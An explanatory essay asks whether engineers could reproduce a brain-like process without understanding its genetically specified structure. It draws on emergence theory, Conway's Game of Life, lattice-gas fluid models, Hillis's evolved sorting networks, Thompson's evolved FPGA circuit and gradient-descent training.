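# Can engineers reproduce a brain-like process without understanding the structure the genome specifies?

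## What it would mean to reproduce a brain's process

A brain's cells pass electrical and chemical signals to one another, and an animal's perception, memory and movement depend on those signals. Engineers and biologists have tried for decades to produce something comparable in software, in computer copies of mapped nervous systems and, more recently, in living tissue grown in a dish. People still disagree about how much a builder has to understand. Some hold that the right rules and the right starting state could produce a process as complex as a brain's, even if nobody fully understood the result. Others reply that a brain works because of structure that genes lay down early and help to rebuild throughout life, and that nobody is likely to reproduce it faithfully without knowing that structure.

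### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. It receives input from other cells, mostly through branching fibres called dendrites. When enough input arrives within a short time, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a longer fibre called the axon towards other cells. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes signals to another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, and the size of the effect varies between synapses. Nobody has counted all the synapses in a human brain. Researchers extrapolate from counts in small tissue samples, and published estimates run from about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) to about 10¹⁵ (a thousand trillion). *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (Hillis, 1988)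 uses the higher figure. For a brain with 86 billion neurons, these estimates imply an average of roughly 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

The genome is an organism's complete DNA, and nearly every cell carries a copy. Genes are the stretches of DNA that cells use to make proteins and other working molecules. A human genome is far too small to list a brain's synapses one by one, so whatever it contributes to the wiring must take another form.

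Gene regulation is the control of which genes a cell uses, when, and how strongly. A neuron and a liver cell carry the same DNA but differ because different genes are active in them. Certain proteins attach to DNA and turn other genes up or down, including genes for more such proteins. Signals from neighbouring cells can trigger the same changes. The developmental program is the whole sequence of gene activity and cell interactions by which a genome produces a body and brain. It builds the brain's scaffolding, which consists of distinct cell types, layers, pathways and first connections, before the animal has learned much from experience.

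Plasticity is the capacity of a nervous system to change its own connections. Synapses strengthen or weaken with use, new ones form, and a young brain discards many that it made earlier. Experience influences which connections change, but the genome specifies the cellular machinery that changes them. The processes that add, remove and adjust connections are restructuring mechanisms.

### Weak and strong emergence

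People who think a builder could do without full understanding usually appeal to emergence, which has at least two relevant meanings. The philosopher Mark Bedau gave the standard definition of the more modest one in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He describes a system with small parts, a rule for how the parts change from moment to moment (the "microdynamic"), and external conditions, which are just the starting state if the system is closed and has no randomness. A large-scale feature of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the microdynamic and the external conditions, but only by simulation. Simulating here means applying the rule to every part, then applying it again to the result, and so on until the feature appears or fails to.

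A system's property is weakly emergent only if no shortcut exists for deriving it from the parts, whether or not anybody has looked for one. It is not enough that the parts lack the property. A cup of water is transparent and a single molecule is not, but as Bedau points out in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, many such properties follow from the parts by an easy calculation. With weak emergence, even an imaginary calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Bedau allows for degrees, including cases where a shortcut exists in principle but is useless in practice. This is a demanding condition, and for most real systems the only evidence for it is that people have looked for shortcuts and found none. The looser term "emergent process" is enough for most of the cases that follow. It means behaviour of a whole system that follows from simple local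 interactions but is hard to predict from them without running the system.

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. No simulation would reveal it, however long it ran. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces a developed version of the idea to C. D. Broad, who wrote in 1925 of wholes whose properties nobody could deduce from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Strong emergence, unlike weak emergence, is incompatible with the view that everything is physical, a contrast that Wilson (2024) also draws in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*.

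Bedau regards strong emergence as logically possible but thinks it plays no useful role in science. He observes that its defenders kept citing the same few papers as evidence, which were by then some 25 years old. Chalmers accepts only one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He thinks it plausible that duplicating a person's brain state would also duplicate their conscious state, because of a law of nature that is not part of physics. So a believer in strong emergence could still expect a perfect physical duplicate of a brain to be conscious. Whether a computer model would be conscious is a separate question, and the disagreement about builders does not depend on it. That disagreement concerns what a brain does and how it does it, which both philosophers treat as weak emergence at most, though Chalmers has some reservations about quantum mechanics.

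### A glider, tick by tick

The usual illustration of weak emergence is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised and the columnist Martin Gardner made famous. It takes place on an unlimited grid of squares, each either alive or dead, and each with eight neighbours. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, gives the rules, which apply to every square at the same instant:

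- A live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A live square with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
- A dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.

One round of this is a tick. Here is what the rules do to a particular pattern of five live squares, with the same patch of grid at each tick and no other live squares nearby:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4

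. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first tick, the live square in the top row and the left-hand square of the row of three each have one live neighbour, so they die. The other three live squares have two or three live neighbours and survive. Two dead squares have exactly three live neighbours and come alive: the one at the left of the second row and the one directly below the middle of the row of three. This leaves five live squares in a new arrangement. Each of the next three ticks also has two deaths and two births, and at tick 4 the original shape is back, one square lower and one square to the right.

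This pattern is called the glider. The game has no rule for movement, and its squares only switch on and off, but the pattern crosses the grid until something gets in its way. Nobody designed it; according to LifeWiki, an online encyclopedia of the game, Conway's colleague Richard Guy noticed the first glider in 1969 while the group was following another five-square pattern, the R-pentomino, by hand. It came out of that pattern at generation 69.

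Once someone has worked through four ticks of a glider's movement, the rest is easy to predict. After 400 ticks, an undisturbed glider will be 100 squares down and 100 across. Because this shortcut exists, the path of a lone glider is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. (Chalmers does count gliders as weakly emergent, but his definition requires only that a phenomenon be unexpected given the rules.) Whether a random scatter of live squares will soon produce a glider does qualify on Bedau's account, because in general one has to run the scatter to find out. He shows two scatters that look much alike. In one, a glider is emerging by tick 26, while in the other, none has appeared by tick 115.

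The R-pentomino is a longer example of the same point. When Gardner first wrote about Life, Conway had tracked the pattern for 460 ticks without learning how it would end up. It settles down after 1,103 ticks. Conway also proved that patterns in Life can work as a general-purpose computer, so no procedure can decide, for every possible starting pattern, whether its activity will ever stabilise.

People still learn things by running the game. Bedau watched many random scatters and reported that most of them quickly produce gliders, and one could measure how often. Nobody derived this knowledge of the whole system from the rules, and builders of complex systems constantly rely on knowledge like this.

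### The two arguments

Hillis's essay is an early statement of the simple-rules argument, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Complex behaviour can follow from simple rules that govern how neighbouring parts affect each other.
2. For many such systems, the only way to find out what the rules produce is to run them.
3. So a builder who sets the right initial conditions (the starting state and the rules) can obtain complex behaviour without working out beforehand how it will arise, and may not understand it afterwards.
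4. A brain's behaviour is an emergent process of this kind.
5. Therefore builders could produce a brain-like process without understanding the result.

The scaffolding argument starts from biology.

1. A brain's behaviour depends on its scaffolding, which a developmental program builds under genetic control before the brain learns from experience.
2. It depends as well on restructuring mechanisms, which the genome also specifies and which keep changing the connections during development and life.
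3. In a human brain these processes shape some 86 billion neurons and at least 10¹⁴ synapses, and only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements would behave like a brain.
4. Builders who do not know the scaffolding and the restructuring mechanisms have no realistic way of getting them right.
5. Therefore faithful reproduction of a brain without that knowledge is implausible.

Life supports the opening steps of the simple-rules argument about as well as any example could, but the argument needs the right rules, and these are hard to find. Bedau tried two small changes to Conway's rule. If a live square needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, every starting pattern he describes soon collapses into a few static or blinking remnants. If both birth and survival need exactly two, nearly every pattern spreads into permanent disorder. Gliders and computers depend on a rule between these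 extremes, and Gardner reports that Conway found it only after a long period of experimentation. Conway did not need to foresee the glider, but he did need many failed attempts and a way of recognising a promising rule. For a grid, that takes some evenings with a board and counters. How much work it would take for anything like a brain is unknown.

A second doubt is whether brains belong in the same class as the standard examples. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, separate "knowledge-out" emergence, in which large numbers of simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour, as in a fluid, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system has drawn large amounts of structured information from a complicated environment. They put brains and trained language models in the knowledge-in class. This classification proves nothing on its own,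 but it means that someone who argues from fluids to brains has to say where the structured information will come from. One possible reply is that the builder can also supply an environment without understanding what the system takes from it.

The scaffolding argument is most open to challenge in its claim that builders who don't understand the brain's structure have no realistic way of getting it right. Evolution produced brains without any understanding, although it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. A copyist can also reproduce a text in a language he cannot read. If a machine could record every relevant detail of a finished brain, the people running it might not need to know how the developmental program produced it. But they would still have to decide which details are relevant, and it is harder to say how much they would need to know to do that.

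### Degrees of understanding and targets of reproduction

"Without understanding it" can mean lacking any of three kinds of knowledge, which Conway's Game of Life helps distinguish. A builder may know general principles, such as that a rule must avoid both extinction and disorder to produce anything interesting. A builder may know the parts and their interactions, which in Life means the exact rule for birth and death. Or a builder may know the full design, meaning what each piece of a working arrangement contributes. The people who combined streams of gliders into logic gates, and the gates into a computer, knew the full design of what they had made. When Conway settled on his rule, he knew the parts and interactions completely but did not know that gliders existed.

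Someone could have an exact list of a brain's connections and still not know the general principles that explain why it works, so the degrees do not fall into a simple order.

Given these distinctions, the two arguments could both be correct. On the simple-rules argument, a builder doesn't need the full design, though Hillis himself thought it likely that one would "at least need to understand some of its principles". On the scaffolding argument, a builder must know the parts and their interactions, including the genetic ones. The remaining dispute concerns the range between a few principles and a complete blueprint: how much detail about cell types, pathways and restructuring mechanisms a builder must put in by hand, and how much can be left for a process to find.

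"Reproduce" is also ambiguous. A builder might aim to match a brain's behaviour, to reproduce the mechanism that causes that behaviour, or to reproduce a particular individual, with that individual's memories and habits. A system that matches only the behaviour is a functional imitation. An emulation is a computer model meant to behave like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal organisation. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, makes the same distinction but calls imitation "simulation", a word Bedau uses in a different sense. The scaffolding argument's conclusion refers to "faithful reproduction", which requires reproducing the mechanism as well as the behaviour.

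Suppose a company trains a language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word, on everything a retired teacher has written: letters, messages and decades of lesson notes. Schons expects systems of this type to excel at imitating a person, and to improve as the data grow. If the teacher's friends could not tell the program's replies from hers, an engineer might say that the company had reproduced her without knowing anything about her brain. A neuroscientist might answer that it had reproduced nothing of her brain. Both would be right, because the engineer is talking about behaviour and the neuroscientist about mechanism.

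A sedative or a small stroke would reveal the difference, because it would change the teacher's replies in ways that depend on how her neurons connect. The program has no corresponding part to sedate or damage. Reproducing a particular person's brain is a further goal. An excellent emulation of some other healthy person's brain would satisfy the neuroscientist but be useless to the teacher's family. Schons thinks an exceptionally accurate model could in theory include a person's memories and personality, but considers it wholly unclear how accurate it would need to be.

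Emulations also differ in how faithful they are. Schons scores models on features such as neuron realism, variety of cell types, and timing precision. His working definition of a biologically faithful emulation requires a verified wiring diagram of all the neurons, detailed neuron models, interacting chemical signalling systems, a virtual body, and complete growth and pruning of connections. By his account, no existing model should count as fully accurate. The growth and pruning requirement makes restructuring mechanisms part of the definition, so anyone who accepts it concedes much of the scaffolding argument before looking at any evidence. It therefore matters whether a given project needs emulation in this strict sense or something less.

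### Three routes

Builders have approached brains, and simpler systems that stand in for them, along three routes.

Growing a system from rules is the approach closest to the Game of Life. The builder chooses a starting state and local rules, lets the system run, and inspects what has formed. Simulated fluids are made this way, as are artificial networks that grow from a compact code. Brain tissue grown from stem cells is an unusual example because the builder chooses the cells and the growth medium, but the human genome already in the cells supplies the most important rules, so no one has to write them.

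Copying a finished structure skips growth. Researchers slice and image a nervous system, trace its connections, and load the resulting connectome into a computer with a model of how a neuron responds to input. They have done this for a worm and a fly, and have tried something similar for pieces of rodent cortex, where they have to infer some connections because measurements are missing. They don't need to know how the wiring came about, but they must decide which properties of a synapse or a cell to record. The model will lack any property they don't record unless somebody adds it back.

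Engineers can train a system to behave in a certain way without a map of a brain or an account of how one grows. They choose a network of simple units, a large set of examples and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. Hillis used a similar method to evolve programs that sort numbers, selecting among random variants. Both methods test only what the system does, so they give no direct reason to expect its internal workings to resemble a brain's.

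## Simulated fluids, evolved programs and an evolved circuit

W. Daniel Hillis designed parallel computers, in which thousands of small processors work at the same time, and wanted to know whether such a machine could think. His 1988 essay is the fullest early statement of the simple-rules argument, but it makes a more cautious case than the one people take from it. Hillis calls the prospect of building intelligence without first understanding it a "seductive idea", but complains that a builder can't learn from emergence alone how to construct such a system or why it would work. Knowing that whirlpools emerge from water molecules doesn't help anyone decide how to connect a network of artificial neurons.

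Hillis therefore asks what a builder would have to find out, beginning with how much memory the machine would need. People memorising random syllables take in about one item a second, which he puts at less than 100 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Someone who learned at that rate for sixteen hours a day until the age of twenty would know less than 50 billion bits. Long-term learning seems to be much slower, so he settles on about a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. He also guesses how fast the machine would have to read its memory, and finds that his own company's computer was already fast enough. But he says the key question is understanding. He thinks a builder would need only a few principles, which might come from experiments on artificial systems, from biology or from theory.

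In a longer version of the essay, republished online in 2002, Hillis compares the builder to a brewer, who doesn't need to know exactly how yeast makes alcohol, only which ingredients, temperature and container suit it. The yeast stands for human knowledge, and the barley soup for an artificial network prepared to receive it, which would take the place of the intelligence people inherit. Human knowledge already exists, as the brewer's yeast does, but the builder still has to make the soup. Hillis thought intelligence was about as likely to appear in a random network of neurons as life was to appear in barley soup, so the network would need careful construction. The scaffolding argument is about this inherited part, which Hillis leaves open. He asks which quantities stay constant while an intelligent system computes, and says he does not know. He thinks the question is worth asking because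 similar ones helped other fields before they had a developed theory. Chemists, for instance, made progress once they realised that the total weight of the substances in a reaction does not change. Constant quantities also matter in his main example, a simulated fluid.

### A fluid made of colliding particles

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of water and air, but physicists can solve them exactly only in a few simple cases, so engineers usually have a computer approximate the solution. Hillis describes a different method, the lattice gas, in which the computer moves a huge number of simple particles around a grid without using the equations. Like the Game of Life, a lattice gas advances in discrete steps and has only local rules.

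Hasslacher (1987), one of its inventors, describes the simplest working version in *Discrete Fluids*. The grid is made of equilateral triangles, so each point has six neighbours, arranged in a hexagon. Every particle has the same mass and moves at the same speed, one link per tick. Two particles at the same point may not travel in the same direction, so a point holds at most six particles. In each tick, particles that have met at a point collide if the rules allow it, and then every particle moves to the next point.

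Suppose that two particles meet at a point, one heading east and the other west, and nothing else is there. Both turn 60 degrees in the same rotational direction. If they turn anticlockwise, the eastbound particle leaves towards the upper right and the westbound one towards the lower left. If they turn clockwise, the eastbound particle leaves towards the lower right and the westbound one towards the upper left. The number of particles stays the same, and so does their total momentum (mass times velocity), which is zero before and after the collision because they move at equal speeds in opposite directions. The rule doesn't include the shape of molecules, the forces between them or their range of speeds.

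The only other collision in this version happens when three particles meet at angles of 120 degrees to one another. Each turns by 60 degrees, so the three leave along the lines they came in on. In all other meetings, the particles pass through one another.

Boghosian points out in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* that the model needs the three-way collision. Along each of the grid's three axes, one can count the surplus of particles moving one way over those moving the other, such as eastbound over westbound. A head-on collision moves an opposed pair from one axis to another, so it changes none of the three surpluses. With head-on collisions alone, the simulated fluid would therefore conserve three separate components of momentum, whereas a real fluid flowing in a plane has two. The three-way collision reverses the surpluses without changing the total momentum, which removes the spurious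 conservation law.

Hillis slightly misstates which conservation laws matter. He names energy and particle number, but these laws are equivalent when all particles have the same mass and speed. Hasslacher notes that the simple model has no separate energy equation. The other essential law is conservation of momentum, which Hillis only implies by saying that the particles collide by the rules of billiard balls. If collisions conserved the number of particles but not their momentum, the particles would spread out like dye in still water, and no current would last long enough to form a whirlpool.

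With both laws in place, vortices form without anyone programming them in. When two streams slide past each other in opposite directions, particles stray across the boundary and carry their momentum with them, which creates a layer where the speed changes gradually from one stream to the other. This layer is unstable, and in the simulations Hasslacher describes, random unevenness among the particles was enough to disturb it. Sets of vortices developed inside the layer and interacted until large vortices dominated the flow. Each vortex is a pattern in the average motion of very many particles, each of which moves only in straight lines with sharp turns.

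Flow past an obstacle changes in stages as the Reynolds number rises. This number measures the flow's momentum relative to its internal friction. At first the fluid circulates behind the obstacle. Then vortices grow there in pairs, break away and drift downstream in a regular pattern. At still higher values, the pattern becomes irregular and the flow turbulent. The lattice gas produced all of these stages in the right order.

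The model's numerical accuracy was less certain. The simulated fluid's measured viscosity (its internal friction) was within about 10 percent of the model's theoretical value, and nobody had yet compared the model in detail with conventional flow calculations. A year later, Hillis claimed that the model's turbulence was "indistinguishable" from that of real fluids, which went further than these results.

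### Why the grid needs six directions

Physicists first tried a square grid, the more obvious choice. *Lattice Boltzmann*, a short history of the field (Frisch, 2009), credits the idea to Hardy, de Pazzis and Pomeau in 1973. In their model, particles travel in four directions, and two that collide head-on leave at right angles to their line of approach. These collisions conserve particle number and momentum, so the model obeys every law Hillis mentions and the one he omits from his list.

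The square model still gives the wrong flow. Boghosian explains that the drag on an obstacle in this fluid depends on how the obstacle is turned relative to the grid, as if a boat met more resistance sailing north than north-east. This made the method useless to engineers, though it didn't trouble the inventors, who wanted it to study the statistics of fluids. Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau published the solution in 1986, thirteen years after the square model.

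The fault is geometrical. In the equation for the large-scale flow, the terms that describe how momentum spreads depend on the particles' directions of travel multiplied together four at a time. To see the effect, we can choose any direction in the plane. For each direction in which a particle can travel, we work out how much of a one-unit step lies along the chosen direction and raise that number to the fourth power, then add up the results. The fluid can behave the same way in all directions only if the total is the same for every direction we might choose.

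| Chosen direction | Total on the square grid | Total on the hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|
| Along a grid line | 2 | 2.25 |
| Halfway between two grid lines | 1 | 2.25 |

On the hexagonal grid, the total is 2.25 in every direction. With second powers instead of fourth powers, the total on the square grid is also the same in every direction, at 2, so this weaker check would not have revealed the problem. According to Hasslacher, all the earlier workers on such models missed this because they thought the geometry of the grid was irrelevant.

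The difficulty is worse in three dimensions, because no regular grid has the symmetry that the equations require. Boghosian describes how Frisch and colleagues got around this in 1987 by finding a suitable four-dimensional grid, with 24 directions of travel, and projecting it into three dimensions. It seems unlikely that anyone would have found this method by trial and error.

Even in the flat hexagonal model, the simulated fluid, unlike real water, behaves differently depending on how fast it moves across the grid, because the grid stands still. In the simplest version, the term describing how a current carries its own momentum has less than half its proper strength. For flows of nearly constant density, users can correct this error by rescaling quantities such as time and viscosity, but someone who did not already know the Navier–Stokes equations could not tell that the results needed correcting.

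Hillis concedes much of this. He says the people who built the model were "physicists who knew a lot about fluids", and they used that knowledge to choose which features of a fluid to keep. This limits what his example shows, but the physicists still did not need the forces between molecules, or need to work out in advance how any particular vortex would form. They knew the general principles extremely well and could invent the parts, because the flow of a fluid hardly depends on what its molecules are like, provided that the collisions conserve the right quantities and the grid has the right symmetry.

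To build a brain this way, engineers would need to identify the few properties of neurons and their wiring that matter and have good grounds for ignoring the rest. Hillis was looking for something similar when he asked which quantities stay constant in an intelligent system. The builders of the lattice gas could also tell that the square grid was wrong by checking it against the Navier–Stokes equations and a century of experiments, whereas nobody has an equation for the overall behaviour of a brain.

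### Evolved sorting programs

Hillis thought physics might be too favourable an example because it is unusually exact, so he offered simulated evolution as a better one. Biologists understand in outline how inheritance and selection improve a population, but they usually can't say how fast it will change or in what direction. Hillis had found that this outline was enough to produce working programs for sorting numbers. *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) gives the details.

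The programs were sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers, a network can compare the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again. These steps turn 3 2 1 into 2 3 1, then 2 1 3, then 1 2 3. Hillis worked on networks that would sort sixteen numbers with as few comparisons as possible. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reduced the figure to 63 and then 62, and in 1969 Green reached 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

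Each individual in the simulated population carried 15 pairs of artificial chromosomes. A chromosome was a string of eight numbers, each naming one of the sixteen positions. The eight numbers specified four comparisons, two successive numbers for each. Where the two chromosomes of a pair agreed, the program received that comparison once, and where they differed it received both, so every individual produced a network of between 60 and 120 comparisons. Hillis set the minimum at 60 to match Green's record.

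The computer scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, and kept the better half of the population. The survivors mated with near neighbours on a two-dimensional grid. Each offspring received a mixture of its parents' chromosomes, with about one random change per thousand sites. After up to 5,000 generations with 65,536 individuals, the best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the result from 1962.

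Hillis saw two problems when he examined the runs. Once a fairly good network had spread through part of the population, any improvement required an intermediate step that made the network worse. Most of the sample lists had also become too easy to separate good networks from mediocre ones. He replaced the fixed supply of tests with a second evolving population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at its location failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, parasites that exposed it multiplied. These runs kept improving for tens of thousands of generations, and the best network they produced had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's.

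That is a good result for a procedure with no theory of sorting in it, but Hillis started the whole population with the same 32 comparisons that begin most of the best networks then known. The search only had to find the remaining comparisons, although it could also change the first 32.

In the 1988 essay, Hillis admits that he doesn't understand in detail how his sorting programs work or how the simulation produced them. If it had failed, he adds, he would have had "very little idea about how to fix it". This looks a little too modest, since he did repair a disappointing search by adding parasites. To do so, he used what he knew about evolving populations, including biologists' work on how parasites keep their hosts diverse. That knowledge would not have helped him work out which comparison to change in a single faulty network.

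His ignorance did little harm here, because sorting networks are easy to check. A network that correctly sorts every list of sixteen zeros and ones will correctly sort any sixteen numbers, and a computer can test all 65,536 such lists. The list of comparisons describes everything that affects the outcome, so anyone can run a checked network on any machine and rely on it without knowing why its comparisons work in that order.

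### A circuit that depended on its surroundings

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used the same general method to evolve a physical circuit. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip containing a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user can set by loading a string of bits. The cells are designed for digital logic, which treats every voltage as either on or off. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment, first presented in 1996, on a ten-by-ten corner of the chip. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of those 100 cells did and which neighbours it took input from.

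The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, putting out a steady 5 volts for one and zero volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the incoming waves, but Thompson provided none and allowed no components outside the chip. Each cell passes a signal on in a few nanoseconds, while the waves the circuit had to time were about 100,000 times longer. Thompson reports that many people thought it couldn't be done.

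Thompson started with fifty random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage for each tone. The fitness score rose with the difference between the two averages. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and made 49 others by recombining and mutating the fitter ones. No string in the first generation could distinguish the tones, and the best one produced a constant 5 volts. At generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, it distinguished the tones except for occasional stray spikes in its output, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson let the process run to generation 5,000. The experiment took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else.

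He used his understanding to design the test. His earlier attempts failed because he scored circuits only by whether the output was above or below the voltage that counts as "on", which gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to calibrate the fitness formula so that a circuit that merely connected its input to its output scored zero, because otherwise the population got stuck on such circuits.

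Thompson then tried to find which cells the finished circuit used. He traced every route a signal could take to the output and discarded the cells that were on none of them, which removed about half. Separately, a program fixed the outputs of cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that mattered, some of which had no route to the output. Fixing the output of one such cell badly damaged the circuit's performance, even though no neighbouring cell took that output as an input.

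These cells must have been affecting the others by some means other than the ordinary wiring. Thompson suggested the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring components, but did not establish which. The odd waveforms he had seen earlier also suggested that the circuit relied on the continuous electrical behaviour of the transistors inside its cells, rather than using the cells as logic gates. Digital designers take care to suppress this behaviour.

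Thompson then tested the circuit outside the temperature range in which it had evolved. The chip had stayed within about five degrees of 31 °C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When he heated the chip to 43 °C, the output for the higher tone began to flicker. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output for the lower tone began to flicker. This didn't surprise Thompson, because the circuit's timing depended entirely on the speed of its components, which changes with temperature.

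He also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previously best string lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another member of the population was already within 0.1 percent of perfect there. After 100 more generations, the population recovered completely.

He expected such a circuit to have trouble on other chips, since no two are exactly alike, but in this paper he only planned to test this. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) provides more direct evidence. Its circuits evolved on the same type of reconfigurable hardware to switch on and off at a chosen frequency, but their actual frequency depended on both the temperature and the particular piece of silicon.

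An ordinary circuit design avoids most of this trouble. Thompson explains that human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts can affect one another, for example with a clock, because otherwise they could not calculate what the system would do. The restrictions waste some of what the silicon can do, but they let a design work on any chip that respects them. Thompson deliberately removed them and got a very small circuit that could use anything in its surroundings.

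The 1,800 bits therefore describe his circuit less completely than a list of comparisons describes a sorting network. They record everything he set, but not the temperature, the power supply or the peculiarities of that region of silicon. He had to change these or probe the finished circuit to learn that they mattered. Someone who copied the circuit from its wiring diagram and left out the cells with no route to the output would have made a copy that looked right but didn't work properly. A map of a brain's connections could be incomplete in the same way if neurons also influence one another by routes it doesn't show.

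As a remedy, Thompson planned to test each string on about ten chips from different batches at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked under all these conditions would score well. He would not need to understand the circuit any better to do this. The plan might well succeed, and the quick recovery on the second region of the chip is some evidence for it. But it protects a circuit only against the kinds of variation included in the test, and Thompson needed to know a good deal about electronics to choose chip batch, temperature and voltage.

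## Neural networks trained from random weights

Almost half a century before Thompson, Alan Turing proposed a similar search, with schooling added. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he asked how a computer might pass for a person in a typed conversation, a test he called the imitation game. He guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. About sixty programmers working at his own speed of a thousand digits a day would need fifty years to fill it, if they discarded nothing.

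Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to work, so an experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be quicker than evolution, because someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a change that will fix it.

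Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Hillis made much the same claim 38 years later. But Turing's plan depends on a child's brain having many blank sheets, and according to the scaffolding argument it has few. If the brain starts with a lot of mechanism, somebody has to program that mechanism into the machine or the education has to make up for its absence.

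### How training works

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each incoming number by its weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. Engineers start with random weights, so at first the output is worthless. A computer then repeats four steps:

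1. It feeds in an example and calculates the network's output, the prediction.
2. It compares the prediction with the right answer and works out a single number, the error.
3. For every weight, it calculates how fast the error would change if that weight alone increased slightly. These rates together make up the gradient.
4. It moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the error.

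This is gradient descent, and a network with two weights is enough to show it. The weights, *u* and *v*, are applied in sequence, so an input of 1 produces an output of *uv*. The correct output is 2, and the error is (*uv* − 2)². The error changes at a rate of 2(*uv* − 2)*v* as *u* increases, and 2(*uv* − 2)*u* as *v* increases. If *u* starts at 0.5 and *v* at 1, these rates are −3 and −1.5. Both are negative, so both weights should go up. Increasing each by a tenth of the size of its rate adds 0.3 to *u* and 0.15 to *v*.

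| | *u* | *v* | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.25 |
| After 1 update | 0.80 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 1.17 |
| After 2 updates | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| After 6 updates | 1.31 | 1.53 | 2.00 | below 0.001 |

Any two numbers whose product is 2 would have solved the problem. Training reached 1.31 and 1.53 because of where the weights started. If *u* starts at 1 and *v* at 0.5, the final values are swapped, and no one could distinguish the two networks by their output alone.

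Engineers train a language model in the same way, with billions of weights. The examples are passages of text, and the prediction is a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The error is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the piece that came next. The error is about 6.9 if that probability was one in a thousand and about 0.7 if it was one in two. Engineers usually then train the model further with other kinds of feedback, such as people's ratings of its answers.

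The engineers choose the text, the measure of error, the size of the steps, and the number and arrangement of the units. Most language models use an arrangement called the transformer, in which the calculation at each point in a text can draw on earlier points. Training sets the individual weights, so the engineers don't decide how the model will represent grammar or where it will store facts such as the capital of France.

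Gradient descent on a large network could get stuck at weights where the error is still high, as a ball rolling down a hilly landscape may come to rest in a high hollow. In *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, the physicist Surya Ganguli (2026) gives a reason why this mostly doesn't happen. At the bottom of a hollow, every direction leads uphill. A network with a billion weights has a billion directions to move in, and Ganguli argues that they are extremely unlikely all to lead uphill unless the error is already close to its lowest possible value. He says this "may play a key role" in explaining why training succeeds. Engineers were training useful networks long before anyone offered this explanation, whereas the builders of the lattice gas had the theory of fluids first.

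### Yudkowsky's objection

*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) criticizes the idea of building an intelligence without understanding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, recalls an acquaintance who admired neural networks because they solve problems and "we don't have any idea how they do it". Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the ignorant person, so it can't be what makes a network work. He compares the acquaintance to someone who wants to build a flying machine and knows only that birds somehow fly. That person needs the concept of lift, which explains how something can fly without being much like a bird.

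He then listed five ways people hope to avoid the problem. One was to match the brain's computing power with a supercomputer and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. Two others were to scan a human brain and duplicate its parts, and to repeat natural selection inside a computer. He accepted that duplication and evolution would work eventually, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. He objected that people who lack insight have no grounds for their hopes, like alchemists who memorised recipes without knowing about atoms. He also thought that someone who did succeed this way couldn't predict that the result would be good for people.

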